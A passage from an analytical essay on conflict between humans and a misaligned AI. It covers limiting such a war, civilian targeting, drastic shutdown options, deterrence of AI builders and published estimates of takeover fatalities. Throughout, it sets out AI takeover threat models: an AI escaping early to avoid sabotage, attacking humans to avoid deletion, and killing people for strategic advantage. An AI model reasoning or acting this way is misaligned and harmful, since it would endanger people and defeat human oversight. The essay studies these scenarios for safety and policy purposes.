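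These replies weaken the claim that humans and AI would have no way to limit a war, but they don't address the possibility that each side might prefer breaking every limit to losing. If defeat meant permanent loss of control for humans or deletion for the AI, the side about to lose would have little reason to stop at an obvious stopping place. The same problem arises in a preventive war. Existential stakes seem a stronger reason than a lack of focal points to expect total war.

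### Restraint towards an enemy who can't reply

Some of the worst episodes in history fit the view that restraint needs reciprocity. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic bombs of its own. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s against an army that couldn't retaliate with gas. Germany didn't use gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, but it murdered enormous numbers of prisoners with it.

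Yet stronger powers have also held back against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965, it didn't use nuclear weapons, even though North Vietnam had no means of bombing it in return. North Vietnam had powerful friends, and the United States had an interest in preserving the general taboo on nuclear weapons, so this isn't a pure case of restraint without reciprocity. But it does show that the victim itself needn't be able to retaliate. An AI might likewise have reason to keep a rule that humans couldn't enforce if several AI systems depended on that rule, or if it expected to meet other rivals later.

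A victor may also want something that only the loser can provide. In 1847, the American general Winfield Scott stopped outside Mexico City because an attack might have scattered the government and left nobody to negotiate with. In 1945, the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers across the Pacific to surrender. Schelling contrasts unconditional surrender with "unconditional extermination" to argue that even a badly beaten country has something to bargain with. An AI that wanted people to stop resisting and keep the power stations running might similarly want a human government to survive.

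This kind of restraint lasts only while the loser's cooperation is useful. As Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a country with enough military force may not need to bargain, because it can take some of what it wants.

Schelling briefly mentions wars that stay limited because one side isn't interested enough to fight harder, or because humanitarian concerns restrain one side or both, but he sets them aside because his subject is mutual deterrence. Such cases matter more here because an AI that disliked killing people wouldn't need a human threat to hold back. But a limit that rests only on one side's attitude is hard for the other side to verify, especially during a war.

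### What the remedies would cost

Goldstein proposes deliberately creating some of the missing symmetries. One idea adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that the United States publish a "price list" of the Soviet cities it would destroy if the Soviet Union invaded particular countries. Goldstein's version would match each human city with a cluster of computers, so that an AI would know what it would lose by attacking.

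Szilard's *An excerpt from "The Voice of the Dolphins"* describes a similar fictional scheme. The Soviet Union lists twelve American cities and says it will destroy one of them if American troops invade Iraq, after four weeks' warning so that everybody can leave. The United States threatens to destroy two cities for every one it loses. The Soviet government replies that if both sides followed this rule, one strike would eventually lead to the destruction of every city in both countries. If each reply doubled the last, the tenth would destroy 1,024 cities. The Soviet government offers to accept the loss of one city for one, measured by population, and an institute publishes population figures to prevent arguments about which cities are equal.

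The story ends peacefully because Szilard chose that ending, so it isn't evidence that the scheme would work. It does show how much the two sides would have to agree on. Anyone can compare cities by population, but there is no obvious exchange rate between people and computers. Four weeks' warning would save a city's residents, but it would also give an AI plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere, so humans would be destroying empty machines. People would probably own many of those machines and depend on them. A government that published such a list would also be telling the residents of each city, in advance, what it would accept in exchange for their homes.

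One argument against preparing to limit a war is that the prospect of an unlimited one gives both sides more reason to keep the peace. Schelling notes that a government may for this reason refuse even to discuss limits. Szilard doubts the value of a strategy that makes war more terrible to the same degree that it makes war less likely. For example, halving the chance of a war would reduce expected deaths only if the war became less than twice as deadly.

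Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. This would give them something to lose and create a border that everybody could recognise, so a war over the border might stay near it. But humans would give up land and help a possible enemy build its own power stations and factories, making it less dependent on humans. Humans would probably also lose much of their ability to inspect the systems there or switch them off. A territory could therefore make a war easier to limit but also make humans more likely to lose it. It would also do little good if copies of the same systems kept running everywhere else, or if the AI didn't care about territory.

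A distinction between civilian and military AI systems might be more useful. Humans could promise to leave civilian systems running during a war if those systems stayed out of the fighting. Many AI systems would then have something to lose by joining in, and people would keep the services that depend on those systems. The Red Cross rules for marking hospital roofs are a rough precedent.

A civilian AI system might become a military one without any visible change, so humans would need to inspect what it was doing, perhaps by confining it to computers they controlled. They would also have to spare systems that might later join the enemy, and stop using their own civilian systems for war. If either side used the civilian label as a disguise, the other would soon stop respecting it.

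Building large data centres away from cities would be simpler, because it requires no agreement with an AI. Humans could then attack the machines without killing city residents. But an AI could also attack a city without damaging its own machines.

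## How far humans would go against a threatening AI

Moving data centres away from cities would let humans fight an AI while killing fewer of their own people, but they might not fight that carefully. Some measures against an AI that had spread around the world could kill huge numbers of people whether or not they stopped it, and governments have often been willing to kill civilians when a war was going badly.

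### What desperation does to restraint

The political scientist Alexander Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons why governments target civilians. The first is desperation, as a government in a war of attrition becomes increasingly anxious to win and to stop losing soldiers. Attacking civilians lets it keep fighting while losing fewer soldiers, and might make the enemy give up. His main example is the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War. The second reason is conquest, as an army that wants to keep the land it takes may kill or drive out people who could resist now or rebel later.

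Democracy doesn't seem to prevent mass killing of civilians. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in the wars of 1900 to 2003. It also found that in wars of attrition, democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, and perhaps more. A plausible reason is that voters punish leaders for the deaths of their own soldiers much more than for the deaths of foreigners.

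International law seems to have done little to protect civilians either. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than those that hadn't.

The data behind Downes's work are rough. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), his dataset covers 100 wars and gives low, medium and high estimates of how many civilians each party killed, and a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether a government targeted civilians directly. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War* objects that nobody knows the First World War's civilian death toll even to the nearest million, and that Downes treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms although some civilians fight and some soldiers, such as army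 doctors, don't. The reviewer accepts that neither problem undermines Downes's basic premise. The yes-or-no judgement probably matters most here, because a long war will kill more civilians than a short one even if nobody targets them.

Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, argues that the United States could avoid deliberately attacking civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because it quickly defeated a much weaker enemy. But an AI that could frighten governments into extreme measures wouldn't be a much weaker enemy. Weisiger's evidence on preventive wars suggests that the war might also be long if humans fought because they feared the AI's future strength.

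Only part of the desperation logic applies to AI. Britain hoped that hungry Germans would make their government stop fighting, but an AI may have no civilians for humans to threaten. Humans would still want to reduce losses on their own side. To protect its own cities, a government might cut off power to a foreign region full of data centres, even though the people living in that region had nothing to do with the AI.

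### What the public would accept

Public opinion might hold governments back. Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* by asking Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground offensive in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or it could try to end the war with an air strike on civilians. Depending on the version of the survey, this was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a conventional strike that would kill the same number, or a nuclear strike that would kill two million.

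War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that most people preferred either of the strikes that killed 100,000 to the ground offensive. The strike that killed two million, or 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier saved, was less popular, but Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half supported it. 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

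Some respondents preferred the ground offensive but would still have backed a president who ordered the strike instead, so public opinion might not stop a leader from striking even when most people would have decided differently. But answering a survey about an imaginary war is very different from ordering a real attack, and the respondents had nothing at risk.

The result may overstate or understate how far people would go against an AI. The respondents were sacrificing foreign lives to save American ones, whereas wrecking the world's power grids or networks would kill people at home too, which should make it less popular. But the respondents were protecting 20,000 soldiers, while people who believed an AI was about to kill everybody would be protecting themselves and their children. War on the Rocks suggests that the desire for retribution also explains some of the support for killing civilians.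 Nobody can take revenge on an AI in the usual sense, so after an attack people might direct their anger at the country whose company built it.

### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer believes that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, except in what he calls a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of an unusual and horrifying kind, well beyond an ordinary military defeat. His main example is Britain in 1940, which faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had almost no means of attack except bombers. Walzer argues, with some hesitation, that bombing German cities was permissible then, but he thinks the justification had lapsed long before most of the bombing took place.

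In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, Bellamy sees at least four major problems with the doctrine. The most basic is that it contradicts the rest of Walzer's theory. Walzer holds that armies can't override people's rights just to produce a better result, but then allows them to do so when the result is important enough.

Other critics worry about who could use the exception. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, argues that if the exception justifies states in killing innocent people, it can justify terrorists too. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether our enemies could also use it. That question is uncomfortable in the case of AI, because an AI whose interests counted morally could appeal to the exception to justify attacking humans who were about to delete it and everything like it.

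Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, objects that Walzer's account is too vague and permits too much. Walzer does define the danger in slightly different ways. He first describes it as unusual and horrifying, but in a later essay he describes it as a threat to both a community's deepest values and its survival. The difference could determine whether an AI that took power without killing anyone would qualify. Permanent loss of human control might well count as unusual and horrifying, but it might not meet the later definition because everybody would survive.

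Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by arguing that the exception is very narrow, since the attack must be necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. He adds that the exception fits Walzer's view that morality has several sources which can conflict. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. But how narrow the exception is in practice depends on how well people judge what is necessary, and they are likely to judge poorly in a crisis involving AI.

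### Could an AI threat meet the conditions?

An AI that was about to exterminate humanity would meet both conditions, but it would be hard to know that it was about to. In 1940 the British government could see German armies across the Channel. But an AI planning to seize power would have good reason to seem harmless until it was ready, so humans might not have clear evidence until it was too late to act on it, and if they acted earlier they would be acting on suspicion.

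Suppose officials examine 10,000 worrying incidents, and 1 per cent of them involve an AI that would kill everybody. Their tests catch 90 per cent of the real threats and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases. They will get 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so each alarm has only about a 15 per cent chance of being right.

Now suppose they have a countermeasure that would kill 100 million people and has a one in ten chance of stopping a real threat. After an alarm, using it would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing eight billion deaths, which averages out to about 120 million lives saved. That is more than the 100 million it would kill, so simply counting lives favours using it. But in the other 98.5 per cent of cases, either there would be no threat or the measure would fail, and 100 million people would die without anyone being saved.

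The numbers are invented, but almost any measure can pass a test based on average outcomes when extinction is at stake. Walzer's conditions are supposed to be stricter. On a plausible reading, they would rule this measure out, because the danger is probably not real, and so hardly imminent, and the attack would probably fail, and so is hardly necessary. But his two conditions describe only the danger. Drastic action against an AI should also require strong evidence that the danger is real and that the action would work.

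Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, give some idea of how officials might handle such uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, with 50 players in all, about a third of them current or former government officials. The players advised the president after a huge cyberattack had disrupted the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

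The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war with it, but if an AI had, they needed China's help to contain the AI. They thought doing both would be very hard. Because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it would be disruptive. They also didn't know how much harm their emergency measures would do to society, and asked for better estimates. Once they knew they were facing an AI, they had to guess its goals, because it didn't communicate.

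The exercises were two-hour role-plays, so they are weak evidence of what a real government would do. The AI threat was also real in every exercise, so they can't show how often a false alarm would fool officials. But the players' response to uncertainty is worrying, because a false alarm and a real attack could look much the same in the first few days.

### Drastic options and what they would do

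*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect: damaging electronics with pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. The paper assumes that somebody has already established that the AI is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat, which the players in the exercises found difficult to do.

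Even with that assumption, he concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable or effective:

- **Nuclear pulses** would do massive damage to the infrastructure people depend on, especially electricity, while their effect on the AI's hardware is highly uncertain. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for a surprise attack and retaliate.
- **Shutting down the internet** would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't be complete. It might slow an AI down, but it wouldn't remove it, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.
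- **Specialised AI programs** would do less damage and seem to him relatively more promising, but they are speculative. A program free enough to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control, while one under tight control might lose.

Vermeer's test for the nuclear option applies to every drastic measure. The measure has to hurt the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than people's ability to survive and keep fighting. An AI with backups and protected machines might recover within weeks, while hospitals, water systems and food supplies would take much longer. Drastic measures would seem most necessary against an AI that has spread widely, but they would also do the most harm then, because humans would have to damage more of the world to reach it.

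His study is preliminary, and he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade an AI, which may well be better. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis so that they have alternatives to a desperate global measure. He also stresses that prevention is much more important because the options are weak.

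### Deterring the builders

One proposal for preventing dangerous AI is to threaten the people who build it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would fear either losing control of the AI or being dominated by the state that had it. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Rivals could sabotage a project covertly or launch an open cyberattack, and would physically attack facilities only as a last resort.

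*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation between states, finds some merit in mutual deterrence because it leads each side to slow the other down instead of speeding up to stay ahead. Acting early would also kill far fewer people. Disabling one project before it has produced a dangerous system might kill nobody, but chasing that system around the world afterwards could be catastrophic.

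AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that quieter methods, such as covert sabotage and cyberattacks, stop working. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that expected to lose its quieter options would have a reason to strike preventively while sabotage still worked. There is also no obvious red line, because "superintelligent" is a matter of degree. States that disagreed about how close a project was could stumble into a war that neither wanted.

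MAIM is also aimed at governments, which have cities and economies to lose. It may stop a misaligned AI from being built, but it gives one that already exists no reason for restraint. If such an AI were hidden in a project that rivals were about to sabotage, the threat might encourage it to escape sooner.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States concentrate on becoming resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it down. A country that can absorb a rival's sudden advance has less reason to attack the rival's laboratories.

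### Would the ability to shut an AI down deter it?

The case for preparing drastic measures is that they could deter an AI, so humans might never need to use them. If people can shut an AI down, it has a lower chance of taking over, and an AI that knows this should be less willing to try, given the comparison of risks and rewards described earlier. If humans gave up the ability to shut systems down, they would be trusting every future AI to behave well without any sanction.

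This argument is correct but incomplete, because preparations can also change what the AI expects to gain from cooperating. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 0.1, and cares only about the average result. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a new shutdown system cuts that chance from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, the AI is deterred. But if the system also leads the AI to believe that nervous officials will probably delete it even if it cooperates, cooperation might be worth only 0.05. The AI would then attempt a takeover with an 8 per cent chance of success, so the system would fail to deter it despite working as designed.

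Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot somebody who takes another step works only if they believe they won't be shot for standing still. Similarly, a shutdown mechanism deters AI systems best when humans use it in response to clear misbehaviour and leave well-behaved systems running. If humans would shut down every advanced AI at the first sign of trouble in any of them, an individual system gains little by behaving well.

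An AI that can see people building a shutdown system also has a reason to act before they finish. They could avoid this by building it in secret, but an AI can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about. Their best option is probably to build it early, while AI systems are still too weak to gain by acting first, and to tell the systems about it once it works.

The threat also has to be believable. Suppose people would lose a fifth of what they have by giving in to an AI's demand, and half by shutting down the world's networks. The AI may reasonably expect them to give in. Threatening a targeted shutdown, in which they would lose a twentieth, would be much more convincing. False alarms would also do less harm, particularly if people kept a copy of the system and could switch it back on after finding it had done nothing wrong.

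So the opposing case supports targeted shutdowns much better than it does the global measures Vermeer studied. The players in RAND's exercises also wanted targeted shutdowns, but Smith and colleagues report that the players rated the government's current ability to carry them out as poor. Many of the machines belong to private companies, some come from abroad, and a shutdown order might fail on a compromised machine unless the off switch were physically built in.

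Stronger defences would reduce an AI's chance of success without threatening systems that behave well. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for such defences and adds that any able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect people from a rogue state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. It is very doubtful that such defences are possible against a system much more capable than their designers. Even partial defences would help, because people whose water and electricity could survive an attack would be less likely to panic and shut both off themselves.

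## Whether an AI that seized power would kill most people

An AI that took over might leave people alive but powerless, or it might kill most of them. Public estimates rarely separate these outcomes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). That figure combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that the disaster kills everybody. If extinction could come only through a takeover, and a quarter of takeovers led to it, a 10 per cent risk of extinction would imply a 40 per cent risk of takeover. If nine in ten takeovers led to extinction, the implied risk of takeover would be about 11 per cent. Other well-known figures are even harder to interpret, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and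 others include the loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. His estimate is about half of everyone alive on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everybody dies. Some takeovers might kill everyone and others almost no one, so the average needn't describe a typical takeover. The numbers are his own judgement, and he calls the work low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

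His definitions affect the result. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without consent so that they become completely different people. He doesn't count people as dead if they agree to become uploads, which are digital copies of their minds that run on computers.

### Three ways a takeover could kill people

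An AI might kill people to win the conflict or to keep power afterwards. How likely this is depends on how much of a threat people still pose to it and how much killing them would reduce that threat. An AI that needed human workers or allies for a while would have a reason to keep them alive.

People could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion, even if they posed no threat. An AI seeking as much energy and computing power as possible might keep building until the oceans boiled, or break down the living world for materials. Whether people survived would depend on how many resources it took to keep them alive, and on whether the AI had any reason to provide them.

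Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a misaligned AI could end up with a strange preference about them, such as wanting everyone to approve of it and altering their brains to ensure it. It might also threaten people to pressure another party that cared about them. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably prefer something less specific than a particular state for the people who happen to be alive. An AI that did have such a motive would not spare people just because leaving them alone took few resources.

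### What it would cost to spare everybody

Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that an AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, but he disagrees about how strong a reason it would need to spare them.

Supporting eight billion people would use a large part of the Earth, but only a tiny part of what an AI could eventually use if it expanded into space. The AI could expand its industry at full speed, pause to move people into shelters, and continue. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For scale, a month is about one 120-billionth of ten billion years. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could reach in the long run.

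Keeping the Earth in good condition would take more resources than sheltering people, though he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about human survival might therefore choose one of the options that use fewer resources, and the survivors could be living in shelters on a ruined planet.

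Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, made a similar argument in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. He argued that people would spend much more than that on things most of them hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. If AI systems had similarly messy preferences, it wouldn't be surprising if they had some small concern for the civilisation that built them.

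The AI might spare people even if it didn't care about them, because aliens it met later might reward it for having kept them alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He thinks somebody with power somewhere probably cares about human survival, and that even a tiny reward might be enough to persuade the AI. This argument depends on much more speculative assumptions than the claim that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources, but he gives it at least as much weight as the possibility that the AI itself is slightly kind.

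### When slight concern would not be enough

An impatient AI might lose a lot by waiting even a month. If it valued each year 10 per cent less than the one before, a month's delay would take away nearly 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, almost nine million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt adds that such an AI is less likely to take over, because much of the value would be gone before the takeover was finished. It should also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

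Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI. If several AI systems are racing for resources, one that stops to protect people may permanently lose part of its share to the others. A loss of one tenth would be a hundred million times greater than a loss of one billionth. They would all do better by agreeing to wait, and each would lose almost nothing by waiting, but they might not trust one another to keep the agreement. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. His assumption about how many AI systems would have power is less dangerous for people than Christiano's.

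Greenblatt also thinks an AI could conceivably care about people a little and never get round to protecting them. He observes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. An AI that was already running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a more basic objection, that an AI that cared slightly about people might spend nothing on them. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of all reachable resources might be a whole galaxy, and the AI might care much more about what else it could do with a galaxy than about people.

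Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however many it ends up with. People often behave this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter accepts this about humans but doubts it holds for AI systems in general. The objection seems right for an AI that cares only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged, but much less convincing for one that objects to killing as such. Nobody knows which description, if either, would fit a future system.

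Slight concern for people is also far too weak to stop an AI from killing them for strategic advantage. Suppose an AI values human survival at a millionth of everything it could gain. Sparing people during its expansion would reduce its gains by only a billionth, so it spares them. But if killing them would raise its chance of staying in power from 98 to 99 per cent, that increase is worth ten thousand times as much to it as their survival. Greenblatt counts any concern above a thousandth as large, but even an AI that valued human survival at two thousandths would kill people in this example. An AI would refrain from such killing only if human survival were among its most important aims or people posed almost no danger to it.

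### How Greenblatt's figures add up

Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill a large fraction of humanity through industrial expansion, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that impatience, competition or error would make a slight motive insufficient, but lowers this to about 15 per cent to allow for a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large. People would then be unprotected in about 28 per cent of takeovers. He reduces this to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all.

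| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people it kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| Killing to win or keep power | Not given | 5% | About 25% |

The figures for killing to win or keep power apply to takeovers in which industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Of the 30 per cent average for expansion, 15 points come from extinction, about 7 from cases in which a large share of people die but some survive, and about 7 from milder cases.

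If the three causes are independent, humanity survives all of them with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. Extinction is then about 22 per cent likely, slightly below Greenblatt's estimate of 25 per cent. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the 75 per cent of takeovers that he thinks humanity survives. This adds about 26 percentage points to his 25, so on average he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people. He doesn't show how he gets the 35 per cent, but combining his other figures gives nearly the same number.

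His estimates for industrial expansion are the most detailed, but outside the extinction cases, killing for power accounts for more of the expected deaths. He reaches the 25 per cent average for it in one step, after saying that the true share could be most of humanity or almost no one. If that average were 50 per cent, the overall expected share of deaths would rise from about half to roughly two thirds. The 25 per cent guess deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about whether an AI would care.

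Greenblatt's estimates have also changed a good deal. In a comment on Soares's essay, he put the chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and he later reduced this to perhaps 20 per cent. Since writing the notes, he has become more pessimistic again about industrial expansion. Axios reports that the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Greenblatt's calculation is still useful because critics can see which guess they would have to change to reach a different answer.

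### Would an AI care at all?

Soares, who argues that building superintelligent AI would probably be fatal, considers an AI completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use both the Sun's energy and the energy in plants, animals and people. Even if it left everyone's bodies alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Christiano finds it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate first, but he doesn't deny that complete indifference could be fatal. He objects that Soares's essay doesn't address the possibility that an AI would care slightly about people, which could easily outweigh the small gain in resources from not sparing them.

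Soares holds that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes extremely capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In his reply to Christiano, he accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved version of whatever it liked rather than preserve the people who already exist, much as humans preserve nature but alter it to suit their tastes. So he and Christiano disagree mainly about whether a very powerful AI's slight concern for people would protect those who already exist.

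A reader commenting on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 85. The reader puts the chance that an AI would acquire such concern in training at about 1 per cent. The reader argues that developers who could instil real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well, and that a botched version of that care would be more likely to lead the AI to create simulated humans who praise it all day. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 in Greenblatt's calculation leaves people unprotected from industrial expansion in about 87 per cent of takeovers instead of 28.

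This argument assumes that concern for people comes from successful alignment. Greenblatt and Christiano think a small amount could arise by accident, much as people came to care about many things that never helped their ancestors reproduce. Christiano can understand an estimate as low as 50 per cent for the chance of slight concern, but not one of 10 per cent. An AI trained on human writing seems more likely to acquire some interest in people than a mind picked at random. But that interest might not include wanting them to live as they choose, and a slightly wrong version of it might be enough to get them killed.

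Christiano's overall estimate in that exchange was about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Greenblatt's estimate was of the average share of people who would die, which was half. A takeover that killed two billion people would count fully towards Christiano's figure, but would count as only about a quarter of humanity in Greenblatt's average. In September 2026, Axios quoted Christiano as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die".

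### Could an AI safely leave people alive?

An AI that wasn't hostile to people might still worry about what they would do next. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares points out that the second might be a serious rival even if humans were not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all forever, particularly when some would try to evade the monitoring.

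Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use few resources compared with feeding the person. Both assume the AI already has an enormous economy. Soares is right that monitoring takes additional resources, but the amount would be tiny for an AI that controlled the solar system.

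The first months after a takeover could be very different. Suppose a newly victorious AI could process ten quadrillion tokens (fragments of words) in half a year. Divided among eight billion people, that is about five tokens per person per minute, far too few to follow everything they say and write. The AI could focus on the people able to build a rival, or confiscate advanced chips, but it would have to be confident that it had missed nobody. If it cared only slightly about people, a small doubt could lead it to kill them. Much of this disagreement is about how soon after a takeover the AI would consider itself secure.

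John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt's estimate is too low. He expects people to resist rather than let industrial expansion kill billions of them, and thinks they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids to fail all at once. They keep deaths down while they work, but deaths could rise very quickly once they fail. He compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

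Levin therefore considers outcomes in the middle unlikely. He gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. From this he gets an expected death toll of about 89 per cent if AI takes over.

That last figure seems to follow only if every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of humanity. If about half of people die in the middle cases, the first two groups contribute 29 and 4 points of expected deaths, and 33 divided by 37 is 89 per cent. But the 63 per cent could include some takeovers in which hardly anybody dies. If such takeovers made up ten of those 63 points, the expected death toll in a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

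The comparison between war and an airliner crash is also doubtful, because everyone on a plane hits the ground together, whereas a victor can stop killing once it has what it wants, as Brazil did after killing Paraguay's president. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, at least for a slow takeover. Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion apply to an AI that already has effectively all power, and people facing such an AI might have no practical way to resist.

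### Weaker AIs and failed attempts

Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people if it takes over. Suppose a very powerful AI would have a 99.9999999 per cent chance of keeping control with everyone alive. Killing them could raise that chance by at most a billionth, so even slight concern for people might be enough to restrain it. A weaker AI with a 60 per cent chance might be able to raise it to 80 per cent by killing most of its opponents, which would be a very strong incentive to do so. It might also carry out threats to make governments surrender, as Christiano suggests, even if it had no long-term reason to want anybody dead.

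The weakest systems couldn't kill many people, though, so the most dangerous AI may again be one of middling strength, strong enough to kill a large part of humanity but not to be safe among the survivors. Even for such an AI, mass killing could backfire by uniting people against it. If it could quietly gain influence for another year, it might do better to wait.

Human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population, which suggests that seizing power needn't be very bloody. But coup leaders want a population to govern, soldiers who will obey them and foreign governments that will trade with them. An AI might want none of these once it could maintain its own machines, so the comparison with coups is most useful for the period before then.

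A failed takeover could also be catastrophic. One commenter on Soares's essay points out that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may be unable to do it, so a failed attempt could come long before any system is strong enough to succeed. Greenblatt's estimate includes deaths from failed attempts that come before an eventual takeover. He also argues that these deaths become more likely when there are many rogue AIs, because only one needs to be in a situation that makes mass killing worthwhile. If each of ten independent systems had a 5 per cent chance of being in such a situation, the chance that at least one was would be about 40 per cent.

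Greenblatt's estimate assumes that a takeover happens, so it excludes failed attempts that are never followed by one. He notes that measures to reduce deaths from failed attempts could be worthwhile even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

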